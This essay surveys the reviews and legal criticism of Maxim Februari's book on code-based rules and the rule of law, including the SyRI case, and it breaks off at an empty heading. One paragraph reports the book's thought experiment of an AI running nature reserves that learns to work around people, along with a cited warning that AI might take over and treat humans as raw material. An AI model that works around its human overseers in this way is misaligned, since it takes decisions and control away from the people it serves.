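# How Maxim Februari's "Doe zelf normaal" was received and criticised

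## What the book argues

*Doe zelf normaal* is a short Dutch essay in book form by the writer, jurist and philosopher Maxim Februari about what happens to law when software takes over telling people how to behave. Februari argues that governments and companies increasingly guide behaviour through data and devices, whereas democracies used to rely on written laws that citizens could read, dispute and sometimes break. The term for this in the book's subtitle is *datasturing*, or steering by data. He believes it endangers the *rechtsstaat*, a state in which all power, including the government's, is subject to law. A close English translation is "state under the rule of law"; Februari (2025), in *Opening Week van de Rechtsstaat*, borrowed a looser gloss from the novelist David Szalay, a society based on law.

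Prometheus, in Amsterdam, published the 141-page hardback in early 2023. The cataloguing site The StoryGraph dates it to 15 February, while the Belgian bookseller Acco's listing, *Doe zelf normaal*, gives 31 January. The subtitle is *Menselijk recht in tijden van datasturing en natuurgeweld*. *Recht* means both law and justice, so English translations of it differ. The legal research project COHUBICOL, in *Hildebrandt participates in debate on smart technologies and climate change* (2023), uses "human-made law in the era of data control and natural disasters". The Dutch Foundation for Literature (Letterenfonds) uses "human justice" on a page that also gives the book an English title, *Give us a break*.

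### Februari and the SyRI case

Februari, born in 1963, studied law, philosophy and art history in Utrecht and did a doctorate on ethics and economics. He is a novelist and a columnist for the newspaper NRC. The Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW) lists the P.C. Hooft Prize among his awards on its page *Maxim Februari*. In his novel *Klont* (2017), a young intellectual warns that a clump of data and algorithms has taken on a life of its own and threatens the world.

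He had also gone to court over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch government system for detecting fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies pooled their files, in practice on residents of neighbourhoods with a bad reputation. A risk model then gave points for each suspicious indicator, and more for rarer ones. Anyone who scored above a preset threshold was a potential hit. After analysts had checked further, the minister could issue a risk report, which marked that person as worth investigating. People could ask whether the register held a report on them, but nobody told them unless they asked.

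A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in 2018. Februari told Amnesty International before the ruling that the coalition had asked him and the novelist Tommy Wieringa to join as individual citizens. The aim was partly publicity. In *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, Privacy First quoted a coalition member as saying that they had wanted a public discussion just as much as an end to SyRI.

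On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court held, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect because it violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the Convention. The legislation gave no insight into the indicators or the workings of the model, so the judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. But the court declared the claims of the two individual citizens inadmissible because they had shown no concrete connection between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The possibility that anybody's data might end up in a project was not enough. The published judgment omits the citizens' names, but Piratenpartij's *SyRI naar de prullenbak verwezen* identifies them as Februari and Wieringa. Piratenpartij, the Dutch Pirate Party, had someone in the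 courtroom.

Februari's side won without a ruling on the substance of his own claim. He had already complained to Amnesty International that individuals had no means of resisting when the government looked into their neighbourhood. They lacked what lawyers call contestability, the possibility of disputing a rule or decision before someone who can change it. Much of the book is about how that possibility disappears.

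### The control paradox

In *Maxim Februari*, the emeritus Delft professor Arie Graafland (2023) summarises the book's starting point: people are stuck between nature and technology, two large systems that are indifferent to them. Climate change seems to call for quick and drastic action, but democratic procedure is slow, so people are tempted to set aside elections, deliberation and basic rights temporarily. Februari worries that this suspension may become permanent.

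Technology is offered as a solution to the problem and to many others, from crime to child abuse, and governments that feel pressed for time accept it. This leads to what Februari calls the control paradox (*controleparadox*), in which people try to control their problems with technology and in doing so hand control over to it. The paradox holds even if the technology works, because a system that reduced emissions or caught fraudsters exactly as intended would still move the decision about how to do it, and at whose expense, out of citizens' reach.

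People go along with this partly because the offer hardly looks political. Februari had made this point in the interview with Amnesty International, using the example of children who take psychiatric drugs to perform better. Someone who proposes to "optimise" health has already assumed an answer to what health and a good life are, but the word makes the proposal sound neutral, and people find it hard to argue against. In the book he applies the same suspicion on a larger scale. According to Graafland, he describes how Amazon, Google, Huawei and other technology companies believe that artificial intelligence can solve the world's problems, and how the World Economic Forum signed a partnership with the United Nations to carry out the UN's 2030 development goals. It then becomes almost unnecessary to weigh one goal against another politically, and companies take over the decisions.

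The two systems also grow into each other. Graafland relays the book's examples of bees that carry sensors in tiny backpacks so that people can monitor the harvest, and of small birds whose transmitters pass signals to larger birds with stronger transmitters, which pass them on to a satellite. These examples lead to a thought experiment about nature reserves that an AI system runs on its own, learning to work around people because people do the damage. Februari also cites Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, on the possibility that AI systems take over technological development and treat humans as raw material, which he admits sounds rather like a film.

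### Rules in code, and who writes them

Most of the argument, though, concerns ordinary objects. In the introduction Februari writes that, all in all, "code steers our behaviour more effectively than a law". A rule in code is a norm built into a device or program, which then enforces it automatically. His example is a supermarket trolley with a sensor that stops it leaving the premises. On a normal day the sensor prevents theft and no one minds. But during Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, people used such trolleys far from any supermarket to help others flee.

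A written ban on taking trolleys away would have served the shop just as well for most of the year. During the flood, people would have ignored it, and a judge could later have taken the flood into account. The locked wheel makes both impossible. Februari argues more broadly that people settle their norms together and keep changing them, and that a norm fixed in code is too rigid to follow those changes or allow for unusual cases.

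Breaking the law matters to him for the same reason. Amnesty International recorded his view that gay emancipation and gay marriage would not have happened without people who broke the law, and that women also had to break laws to gain their freedom. The interview includes two cases that show what changes when the rule is hidden. A black woman who sits in the front of a bus where the law forbids it can challenge that law in court, and other people can see what is wrong with it. A Moroccan-Dutch boy whose travel card no longer opens the station gate, because of some algorithm, can jump over the gate. But if the police arrest him, he cannot show that the data were unjust, because he does not know what the rule was. Letterenfonds raises a milder version of the question, using the example of cars that cannot exceed the speed limit.

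Februari had been working on this idea for some years. In the preface to *De onbetrouwbare verteller*, a collection of columns and essays, Februari (2019) observed that written text was disappearing from the culture, with the novel turning into a television series and the statute book into a set of algorithms. Once legal rules exist as software in traffic lights, search engines, entry gates and medicines, he wrote, people can no longer discuss how to interpret them, because they can no longer read them. He asked himself whether the loss was a bad thing, answered "perhaps not", and thought that a splendid new world might come out of it. He wanted to stop and consider the change before it was complete.

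By 2023 Februari could use an example that nearly all his readers had carried on their phones, the QR code that served as an entry pass during the corona pandemic. Graafland explains in his account of the book that a paper vaccination booklet records a fact about its owner, while the phone also enforced the rule at the door, without an official having to decide anything. If the government combined this pass with others in one digital wallet and then added people's social media profiles, Graafland continues, compulsion would have replaced law.

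The example also shows why Februari does not think privacy protection is enough. Even if nobody could look into the data on the phone, the door would still open for some people and not for others, under a rule that had gone through none of the procedures required of a legal rule. Protecting personal data keeps powerful parties from watching people, but it does not settle who may impose rules by machine or what someone can do about a wrong one.

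Companies often write the code. Following the constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier, Februari argues that the power to make rules has partly passed from government to technology firms and software developers, whose "smart" cities, fraud-detection algorithms and social media limit what other people can do. He calls this the "state power of private enterprises". Platforms have set up their own systems for settling disputes, and Graafland mentions an AI system from Google's sister company DeepMind that makes decisions by majority preference. Such developments worry Februari because he sees democracy as a way of living with conflicts over values, which requires compromise and protection for minorities, and counting preferences provides neither. Letterenfonds describes the end point as technology that removes disagreement by treating people as data, so that machines make public decisions based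 on what they have recorded about everyone's wishes.

Februari has two objections to the obvious solution, supervision. He illustrates one with an aircraft, whose parts affect one another, so that the failure of a minor component can disturb the others and bring down the whole system. Something similar applies to a society in which many parties collect and analyse data about the same people at the same time. The Netherlands and the European Union, however, supervise applications one by one, and human rights tests and ethical checklists do the same, so an inspector could approve every application and still miss their combined effects.

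His other, more fundamental objection is that one cannot leave oversight of digitalisation to the structures of the old government, because that government "is in fact no longer there, it has been replaced". He means that, although ministries, inspectorates and courts still exist, the state now does much of its own work through the same systems it is supposed to supervise, and has let some of its rule-making pass to the firms that build them. Proposals to bring technology back within the bounds of the rechtsstaat assume that those bounds have stayed where they were, when on his account technology has already moved them.

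### Talking about norms

Februari's remedy is for people to talk with one another, in person and in human language, about which behaviour they find desirable. Graafland lists courtrooms, reading groups, cafés, talk shows and parliament among the places he has in mind. Februari argues that norms and values cannot be expressed as unambiguously as code requires, and that the vagueness of ordinary words allows people to keep arguing about what a norm means in a new situation. He therefore calls this the age of legal scholarship, the social sciences and the humanities, not of AI or robotics. Even those disciplines cannot settle the matter for everyone else, since many of the problems are political or moral.

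Februari's remedy is also partly legal. He argues that companies and algorithms must be subject to basic rights and principles of law, including access to an independent judge and a ban on arbitrary treatment. But he doesn't want public discussion to wait for the lawyers. Letterenfonds quotes his concern that specialists and academics may keep most of what is known about the coming changes to themselves, and his wish to get it from them in time for a public discussion.

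The title *Doe zelf normaal* means "act normal yourself". It is a retort to *doe normaal*, "act normal", which Dutch people say to someone who misbehaves. A person who is told to act normal can always answer this way and start an argument about what counts as normal, but someone whose trolley has a locked wheel has nobody to say it to. The word *zelf* also appears in the publisher's blurb, reprinted by Acco, in the question of whether we can go on setting the norms for our behaviour ourselves. The English title, *Give us a break*, keeps the irritation but loses the reference to norms in *normaal*.

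## What the published reviews said

Two critics published long, signed reviews of *Doe zelf normaal* in 2023. Laura de Vries, a researcher at the think tank of the liberal party D66, reviewed it in the April issue of the think tank's magazine, *Idee*. Graafland's review appeared on 26 August in Wynia's Week, a twice-weekly opinion site funded by donations. Both accepted Februari's diagnosis but had doubts about what should follow from it.

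### The comparison with Verhoeven

De Vries reviewed the book together with *De democratie crasht* ("Democracy is crashing") by Kees Verhoeven, which came out within weeks of it. Verhoeven sat in parliament for D66 for almost eleven years, handled digitalisation for the party and did not stand again in 2021. He argues that digitalisation has a hold on politics and that politicians have no control over it, and he supports this with inside stories. In one, the head of a security service threatens to fire staff if they bring up the legal basis of their methods again. In another, Ferd Grapperhaus, as minister of justice, dismisses the risks of a law that lets public bodies and private parties exchange data on a large scale. De Vries thinks these stories mostly confirm what people already knew about how little politicians understand digitalisation.

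Verhoeven describes politicians' boundless faith in data as "dataism", a term he takes from academic writers. He thinks this faith explains why governments build large systems to check on citizens without first considering how those citizens will be affected. On the same subject, De Vries mentions SyRI and tax authority algorithms that selected people by nationality.

Verhoeven wants to ban smartphones from the plenary chamber. He argues that reading and writing bills takes time and rest, but social media keep politicians reachable at all hours, which harms their concentration and health. He also draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on biases, the systematic errors in thinking, and proposes that parliament compile a volume about them. For companies, he proposes a tax on revenue from digital technology, the break-up of firms with too much market power, and a legal status for the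 largest ones as companies vital to society.

De Vries finds the link between biases and digital policy awkward and thinks the psychology distracts from the proposals about companies. But she doubts that even these proposals reach the core of the problem. She asks how anyone can regulate digital technology and big technology firms while technology is also changing the law itself, and she credits Februari with raising that question.

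The two writers agree that people now look to technology to solve nearly everything. They disagree about the rechtsstaat: Verhoeven thinks it is under pressure, while Februari thinks it is turning into something else. If Verhoeven is right, parliament has suitable instruments but uses them badly, and better-informed, less distracted members could correct that. If Februari is right, even those members would be passing laws for a society in which devices and software determine much of what people can do. A digital tax would raise money from software companies without changing their software. Breaking up a large maker of trolley locks would create several smaller ones, but the locks would still jam the wheels during a flood.

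De Vries is right that Februari's question goes deeper, at least for rules in code. She passes rather quickly over the other half of his argument, which is about companies. He complains that private firms have acquired something like state power, and breaking them up would reduce that power even if the code stayed the same. Classing them as vital would address his complaint more directly. It would mean accepting that these firms do public work, and it could give the state a reason to impose public duties on them.

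De Vries does not raise a difficulty in Februari's position. She repeats his claim that the old government has in effect been replaced and so cannot oversee digitalisation, and she builds her closing question on it. Yet an ordinary court stopped SyRI, one of the examples in her own review, by applying a human rights treaty from 1950, so the old structures worked in that case. Februari could answer that it took a coalition of organisations to get the ruling, that the court turned him away as an individual, and that politicians still wanted to pool data. The law that Grapperhaus defended goes further than SyRI, since it extends the exchange to private parties. These are good reasons to think the old structures are weak and slow, but they do not establish that the structures have gone. The difference matters because the kind of reform Verhoeven has in mind can strengthen a weak court.

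### Whether the book has an answer

De Vries concludes that however hard politicians work on their personal biases, they will still have to work out what the "constitutionalisation" of technology means. She does not define the word, which legal scholars generally use for placing private or technical power under the kinds of limits a constitution places on a government, such as basic rights and review by a judge. She admits that she, like Februari, does not have the answer yet, and says only that a ban on smartphones in parliament is no structural solution.

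This criticism is gentle, since she includes herself in it. It also leaves out Februari's own proposals that people settle their norms by talking to one another and that companies and algorithms be bound by basic rights. Graafland asked the same question of the book ("How, then?") and thought it clearly answered that people should talk to one another, which he calls an embodied conversation.

The two reviewers are judging different things. Februari says where norms should come from, and Graafland's word "clear" is fair on that point. He says much less about how an agreed norm gets built into the machine. If everyone in a café, and later everyone in parliament, agrees that trolley wheels should unlock in a flood, somebody must still oblige the shop or the manufacturer to change the lock, check that they have done it, and decide who declares a flood. Those tasks require a law and an inspectorate.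 De Vries's admission is most damaging here, because the remedy seems to need the institutions whose disappearance the book reports.

Other readers counted the lack of a solution in the book's favour. Letterenfonds quotes a review from the Flemish weekly *Humo*, whose critic observed that Februari does not deal in ready-made answers and admired him for feeling his way through the dark regardless. The reasoning, in the critic's description, advances in small, sure steps, with anecdotes along the way, one of them about voting with your toothbrush. (Presumably the toothbrush is a connected one, which reports its owner's habits to whoever is collecting preferences.)

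That defence has some merit. An author who believes that citizens should set their norms together would weaken his own argument by giving them a finished scheme, and Graafland notes that the book is an essay, which sets out reflections and examples in an orderly way. But a writer can leave the content of the norms open and still explain how citizens could make their decisions binding on a software company. The legal principles that Februari invokes only begin to explain this.

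Graafland has a related reservation about who should take part in the conversation. He replies that the value of Februari's appeal to the social sciences and the humanities depends on which sociology and which political philosophy one means. He does not elaborate, and in the next sentence he partly withdraws the point by noting that Februari does not leave the matter to scholars alone.

He could have pressed harder, because the social sciences include research that treats people as sets of preferences to be measured and then steered, and designers of data systems readily draw on it. Verhoeven's book gives a small example. He went to psychology for help with a political problem and came back with a proposal for a volume on thinking errors, which de Vries thought beside the point. Appealing to the social sciences in general therefore leaves open whether the experts consulted will defend open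 argument about norms or offer a better way of managing behaviour. Februari insists that the final judgement is political, which answers the most serious part of this objection but does not help a reader choose between the experts.

### Climate policy and the courts

On the whole, Graafland admired the book. He called it a clear and critical description of today's "thinking technology" and its consequences for law, justice and politics, and found it highly topical, fluently written and well informed. He said several times that Februari was right, for instance in concluding that the rechtsstaat is under pressure.

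Graafland also uses his review to express his own opinions, and he moves between them and the book's without much warning. For example, the headline attributes to Februari the statement that we must not let ourselves be blackmailed by crises that supposedly only artificial intelligence can solve, but Graafland never quotes him saying so in the text. The attribution is safe enough where Graafland writes "says Februari" or "writes Februari". Elsewhere he remarks that during the pandemic people simply had to believe "Big Pharma" about vaccines, that many climate scientists care more about the climate than about democracy, and that many politicians of the green left would welcome nature reserves run by AI. He doesn't attribute any of these remarks to Februari, and the third is a gloss on one of Februari's thought experiments.

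The same goes for the passages on Dutch climate policy. Graafland cites the housing minister Hugo de Jonge, who said that compulsion was unavoidable in taking homes off natural gas, and mentions the buyout and expropriation of farms. He also cites Lucas Bergkamp, a critic of the Urgenda ruling. The environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch state, and the courts ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. Bergkamp argues that judges have since justified their interventions with the fallacy that science makes it necessary to bypass democratic procedure.

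Part of this matches the book, since Februari worries about what the climate emergency may do to democratic procedure, but one can share that worry without agreeing on how serious the emergency is. De Vries, writing for a party that wanted more climate policy, states as a fact that the climate crisis demands quick and adequate action, and presents the threat to democratic procedure as a further danger arising from it. Graafland writes that climate change "is presented as" a far greater problem than Covid, and all his examples are of government going too far. De Vries thus used the same passage of the book to warn about how climate policy is conducted, while Graafland used it to argue against the policy. Februari's thesis is compatible with both readings, which may help explain why both reviewers welcomed it. The blurb, reprinted on the book's sales page in Boom's online bookshop, describes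 nature as well as technology as steering policy and making decisions for people. This fits de Vries's reading better, since it treats climate change as a real force and not as a pretext.

Graafland's second reservation follows from his scepticism about Urgenda. He writes that Februari's trust in the present courts is "just a little greater than mine", because the law already seems to him too politicised on climate.

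Februari's record suggests a rather wary kind of trust. In *Je moet soms flink tegen de wet aan duwen* ("Sometimes you have to push hard against the law"), Amnesty's interview from before the SyRI ruling, he complained that government was becoming ever harder to approach and understand. People on SyRI's list might notice only a tax inspector or a member of an intervention team at the door who wanted a chat. Someone in that position goes to a judge because there is no one else to go to. The coalition that Februari joined said SyRI violated the right to a fair trial, among other rights, so it was fighting partly for access to a judge.

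Februari's argument requires that people can still contest decisions, not that judges are right. Urgenda meets that requirement rather well, because the state appealed twice, the judges explained their reasoning in public, and Bergkamp and Graafland could read and criticise it. By contrast, someone whose travel card fails to open a gate is given no reasoning to criticise. When Graafland complains about the courts, he is in this sense using the freedom that Februari wants to keep.

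It is not inconsistent, though, for him to welcome judges' intervention when they stop a surveillance system and object when they order emission cuts. Both rulings rested on the European Convention on Human Rights, and in both the judges overrode the policy of an elected government. But the SyRI judgment took a power away from the state, whereas the Urgenda judgment required the state to reach a target, even if it left the choice of measures to politicians.

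The objection could also be made more damaging to Februari's argument. If Bergkamp is right, urgency makes judges as impatient with procedure as it makes politicians, so access to an independent court protects people less in an emergency than the book assumes. Graafland does not develop this point, and one disputed climate case would not prove it. But because Februari relies on courts as one of the places where norms remain open to argument, the book should address how courts act under time pressure.

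### Shorter notices and missing ones

A third piece, *De wereld is geen computer* ("The world is not a computer"), appeared in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* on 31 May 2023. The research portal of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam lists it among the university's popular publications, so a member of its staff probably wrote it, but the record lists no author. According to the abstract, policy sometimes relies largely on figures and data, as in the pandemic and the climate crisis, and Februari asks how this relates to law and democracy. The abstract does not evaluate the book.

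Its emphasis differs from de Vries's, which affects how far-reaching Februari's claim sounds. When a minister closes schools because of infection figures, members of parliament can still question the minister about that decision, but they cannot question an entry gate. Februari thinks the law is changing because data carry out decisions. Using data as evidence for a decision is an older and more manageable problem.

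The warmest praise on record comes from Tzum, a Dutch literary weblog. Its reviewer wrote that nobody had ever produced such an accessible and important text on how information technology erodes citizenship and the rechtsstaat. Letterenfonds quotes this review and the one from *Humo* without naming either reviewer. The quotations appear on a page that also lists a contact for foreign publishers interested in translation rights, so Letterenfonds had a reason to pick flattering ones. They are evidence that two more reviewers liked the book, but not a reliable guide to the rest of their opinions.

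The four lines of praise on Boom's sales page are even weaker evidence, because they are about Februari or his work in general and don't mention *Doe zelf normaal*. NRC praises his command of his material, his humour and his imagination, and *Het Parool* says that he sees past smokescreens to the real problems. The juries of the J.L. Heldringprijs and the C.C.S. Croneprijs compliment his originality and his concern for the world.

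There are few reviews by ordinary readers. In StoryGraph's summary of 21 members' reviews, three-quarters of the votes on mood were for "reflective". The pace was rated slow by 28 per cent and fast by 14 per cent, which may mean only two people and one person respectively.

No review is easy to find in *NRC*, where Februari has his column, or in *Trouw*, *de Volkskrant*, *De Standaard* or the law journals, though some may exist behind paywalls or in print. The lack of a lawyer's review is the more serious gap, because the reviewers whose arguments are on record do not question a claim the book makes about law. De Vries quotes Februari's sentence that code steers behaviour more effectively than a law, and Graafland repeats it almost word for word as fact. Neither asks what "effectively" means here, or how often people find a way around the code.

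## Objections from law and technology

One lawyer who could have questioned that claim was Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor in Brussels and Nijmegen who studies how computers affect law. The Amsterdam debating centre De Balie scheduled an evening on *Doe zelf normaal* for 20 February 2023. Hildebrandt's research project, COHUBICOL, and the Brussels research group LSTS both announced her as a speaker and named no one else. COHUBICOL said that other academics from law, philosophy and the study of algorithmic systems would join, along with journalists and writers, and that excerpts from the book would guide the discussion.

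The central question was how to involve society at large in discussing how the rule of law must adapt to climate change and smart technology. This question suited Februari, since it presupposes that the rule of law has to adapt and that the public should have a say in how. De Balie offered a livestream, but no recording or report has turned up, so it is unknown whether Hildebrandt agreed with the book or what anyone else said about it. De Balie returned to the theme in May 2026 with an evening on how to "update" the rechtsstaat, with Februari as guest.

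No published objection to the book from any other specialist in law or technology has turned up either, but the existing literature suggests two. Rules in code may be older than the book makes them sound, and the book may give too little credit to what digitisation does well. The scholars whose work these objections draw on were writing about other subjects, several of them before the book came out, so the objections have to be judged on their merits and not as anyone's verdict on Februari.

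### How old the idea is

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates what people do online much as law does elsewhere, and summed this up as "code is law". Three years later the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how decisions on student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands had been automated. Officials first decided each case themselves, then used a computer to help, until eventually the computer decided cases without them. The system's designers now made choices that officials had once made.

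In a 2019 preface, Februari admitted that his worry about legal rules inside traffic lights was not entirely original. He traced it to "The Retreat from the Word", a 1961 essay by the critic George Steiner. Steiner argued that language covered nearly the whole of reality until the seventeenth century, and that mathematics and chemical formulas have since taken over large parts of it.

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Computationeel tegenspel* (roughly "computational counterplay"), came closest to the book. She wrote that lawyers notice text about as much as fish notice water, although the law they practise depends on it. Once a law is published, the legislator cannot correct every misreading, so people argue about what the words mean and an independent judge decides. The government thus loses control over the meaning of its own rules and becomes subject to them too. For Hildebrandt, this combination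 of contestability and predictability is the core of the rechtsstaat. She calls the ambiguity of legal language a feature and not a bug, which provides the theory behind Februari's liking for vague words.

Reijer Passchier, on whom Februari draws for his account of corporate power, explained in Boom's *Snelheid is een wapen van Big Tech-bedrijven* (2025) that people can disobey the law but not computer code. The criminal law forbids killing, but a person can still choose to kill and risk prison. Code is more like a building, where nobody can walk through a wall that has no door. Passchier also gives examples from before the internet. Companies set the gauge of the railways in the nineteenth century, and later determined how fast cars could go and whether they had seat belts.

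So the idea is old, which is not a serious problem in an essay for general readers. The age of the practice is a bigger problem for Februari. If companies have been fixing what people can do since the early railways, and the rechtsstaat developed over the same period, it is not obvious why the same practice should now be destroying it. Passchier answers that rail gauge affected only the railways, while code gets into everything and shapes society more with each process that goes digital.

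That seems right, but it makes the matter one of degree. The claim that code is taking over more and more of what laws used to do is easy to defend. Supporting Februari's stronger claim, that something else has already replaced the old government, would require some measure of how much code has taken over. Passchier gives none in the interview, and the book's reviewers do not report one.

The book's main addition to the older work is the link between code and emergency. Lessig was writing about the internet and Hildebrandt about legal software, while Februari's control paradox offers a reason why people frightened by a changing climate would themselves ask for rules in code. Februari also wants people to be able to disobey a decision, whereas Hildebrandt asks only that they be able to object to it.

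### A speed limit on a sign, in a camera and in a car

Letterenfonds illustrates the book with a car that cannot speed, and this example is a good test of where the loss occurs. Suppose a man is driving his daughter to hospital at night because she can hardly breathe. The limit is 80 kilometres an hour and he wants to do 110.

If the speed limit is only on a sign, a driver can decide to ignore it. An officer who stops him can listen to his explanation, look at the back seat and let him go. If the officer fines him anyway, the driver can object and eventually tell a judge what happened.

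A driver in an emergency can still do 110 past a speed camera. He can't explain himself at the roadside, because the camera flashes at everyone above its threshold. But when the fine arrives in the post, he can object to the public prosecutor and then go to court, where the emergency counts. This is roughly the situation Bovens and Zouridis described, in which the official no longer has discretion but people can still go to a judge. Software can even make it easier to reach the judge. In her lecture *De Constitutionalist en de puzzel van algoritmische besluitvorming* (Meuwese, 2022), the Leiden legal scholar Anne Meuwese mentioned commercial services that predict very accurately whether it makes sense to object to a traffic fine and then handle the objection for the driver.

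In the third case the car holds him at 80. He cannot break the rule, so there is no offence to excuse and no fine to contest in court. He could sue the manufacturer or the state afterwards, but he would have to prove that the extra speed would have helped his daughter, whereas the man with the fine only had to explain why he was in a hurry.

The decisive change is therefore the move from camera to car, not from paper to computer. Much digital government works like the camera, in that a computer calculates a tax assessment or an allowance and the recipient gets a letter and can dispute the result. But a system can also remove the chance to dispute without preventing anyone from acting, as SyRI did by flagging people without notifying them.

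The example also helps clarify the word "effectively", which the reviewers did not address. A built-in limit stops more speeding than a sign does, but not all of it. Dutch teenagers have long souped up mopeds with factory-set speed limits, and the police stop them for it. The built-in limit therefore still needs an ordinary law against tampering, enforced by the police and possibly a judge. Passchier's wall without a door better describes a platform, because its code runs on the company's own machines, where users can't tamper with it.

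In another speeding example, Meuwese imagines that an AI system that looks for patterns in data might suggest enforcing the limit by keeping men who subscribe to a particular newspaper and earn above a particular amount out of Teslas. She leaves open whether such a rule would be accurate. She objects that no legislature would have adopted it and that the men might never learn of it. The car that holds its driver at 80 at least enforces a limit that parliament or a ministry chose and that the driver can read on a sign. Because nobody chose the Tesla rule, Februari's argument applies to it more strongly.

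### What digitisation does well

The best case for digitisation rests on the flaws of human officials. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, Meuwese saw a revival of trust in human judgement, and she was wary of it. Officials who tailor decisions to the person in front of them may also discriminate or favour their friends. When a computer decides, at least the outcome is not determined by the impression someone makes on an official. The immigration service had just been in the news for ethnic profiling through a risk model of employers who brought in skilled migrants, and somebody had added the variable at fault by hand.

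The legal scholar Johan Wolswinkel went further in his inaugural lecture in 2020. According to Hildebrandt, he argued for a right to algorithmic decisions in administrative law and suggested that they would solve the problem of arbitrary government. In *Recht en tech* (2024), an issue of the Dutch judiciary's journal Rechtstreeks, the appeal judge Christiaan Baardman said that digitisation had evident advantages and that judges should be honest about them. It helps courts to pick out cases they can settle quickly, prepare hearings sooner and find things in very thick files.

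Another possible objection is that a right to contest decisions favours people who are able to use it, since objecting takes time, nerve and some command of official Dutch. For someone who lacks these, an allowance that a computer calculates correctly and pays on time is worth more than an excellent right of appeal. A car that cannot speed would also prevent some deaths, and people rarely need to speed to a hospital at night.

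There was also wider impatience with gloom about technology when the book came out. The internet pioneer Marleen Stikker gave an interview about "techno-angst" in 2023, and in June of that year Mark Rutte, then prime minister, spoke of AI as an opportunity. Neither is known to have been referring to *Doe zelf normaal*.

Letterenfonds describes Februari as far from pessimistic about the future. His main reply would probably be that law is ultimately about justice, not administration and efficiency, a point made on the same page. In a speech opening a week of events about the rechtsstaat, Februari (2025) similarly said that it matters whether a state governs by moral weighing or by numerical calculation.

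This answer to the case for digitisation is too quick, because speed and equal treatment are part of justice and Februari cannot weigh them against it. An allowance that arrives eight months late is an injustice to a person who needed it for the rent, and so is a refusal that depends on which official happened to get the file.

In a better reply, Hildebrandt argues that Wolswinkel confuses legality with legalism (applying a rule rigidly whatever the case) and discretion with arbitrariness. An officer who lets the father drive on uses discretion and can say why, whereas letting a friend drive on is arbitrary and would be hard to explain to a judge. A machine that removes both kinds of leniency achieves equal treatment only by wronging the father.

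The reply depends on somebody checking the officer's reasons. Hildebrandt points out that a judgment must hold up on legal grounds, whether or not the judge was grumpy or had eaten badly. An algorithm that predicts outcomes correctly still provides no such grounds. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had made the same point about self-learning systems, and the court in the SyRI case quoted it. This argument is convincing for decisions that get a proper review. But a biased official can also write respectable reasons, and most people never appeal, so Meuwese's worry still applies to the many decisions that nobody looks at again.

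The two sides differ less in practice than the argument suggests. Hildebrandt does not ask governments to give up automation, but she wants the legislature to decide, when it drafts a law, whether code will help to carry it out. She also wants people to be told when a system judges them, and to be able to easily find a button marked "objection" or "appeal" that puts them in touch with a competent person. In her view, these protections must not depend on the goodwill of whoever designs the software. Meuwese suggests a flag on the official's screen that marks a case as needing human attention without showing which circumstances triggered it.

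With this approach, a driver could override the car's speed limiter in an emergency. The car would record the override, and the driver would explain it later. Careless speeding would mostly stop, and the father would still reach the hospital. A supermarket could fit its trolleys with a similar override. For everyday rules, then, much of the benefit of automation is compatible with contestability, provided that the law requires manufacturers to build in the override.

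An override works less well for the kind of lawbreaking that Februari values most, because it is a permission and the designer decides when to grant it. The woman on the segregated bus rejects the rule itself rather than claiming an emergency, and no designer who supported the rule would have given her a button for that. Better procedures therefore do not answer the book's argument about this kind of lawbreaking.

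### Hildebrandt and Passchier since the book

Hildebrandt has kept to her middle position. In her article in Rechtstreeks, she argues that the gap between a legal rule and its application makes contestation possible, and that closing it is a judge's job, which no algorithm can do. She thinks AI may still be useful to lawyers, depending on how it is designed and used. She warns against embracing or rejecting legal technology wholesale, because either attitude seems to excuse lawyers from studying it, which leaves the design choices to others.

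Her team of lawyers and computer scientists therefore selected thirty items, including commercial products, research papers and datasets, and asked what the makers claimed for each and whether they had backed up the claim. Outsiders mostly could not check the claims for commercial products, because the business model relies on secrecy. She also discusses RegelSpraak, a language in which the Dutch tax authority writes rules that a computer can execute. Such a language suits calculations with clear conditions, but a judge may struggle to find out whether the software is a correct translation of the law. This worry is more specific than any the reviewers report from Februari's book, and it would be easier to act on.

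Passchier is gloomier than Hildebrandt, though he does not go as far as Februari on the state. In the interview with Boom, he agreed with the former European politician Marietje Schaake that there was a "tech coup", but said that states and the European Union had not lost all their power and that governments and large technology companies needed each other. The companies' advantage is that they can move across borders and play states off against one another. He also had little faith in breaking them up, because after the United States split AT&T into smaller companies, one of those grew into a large AT&T again.

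By September 2026 he was not sure that the democratic rechtsstaat would survive the power of these companies, according to Knapen (2026) in *Jurist holt achter AI aan, maar zou er eigenlijk wakker van moeten*. This need not contradict the earlier interview, since a state can outlast its status as a rechtsstaat.

Passchier's remarks about speed bear most directly on Februari's remedy, which is for people to discuss the coming changes in time. Passchier said that companies release unfinished products very fast, and that ChatGPT was already in use in government offices, businesses and schools before a public debate could begin. If he is right, the discussion Februari wants will usually come too late. Passchier observed that nobody would accept such a procedure for medicines or food. A similar rule for certain software, keeping it off the market until someone had tested it, would give that discussion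 the time it needs.

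## Februari's replies and the book's influence

Februari does not think this discussion has started. In a speech in September 2025, two and a half years after *Doe zelf normaal* came out, he complained that public debate had long been about what technology does to citizens and was still not about what it does to the state. The speech is the closest thing to a reply to his critics on record, although he mentions neither them nor the book. No published reply to de Vries or Graafland has turned up, nor has any interview about the book from 2023, though there may be some on the radio or behind a paywall. The Amnesty interview dates from the SyRI case, before the book came out.

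### Democracy and the rechtsstaat

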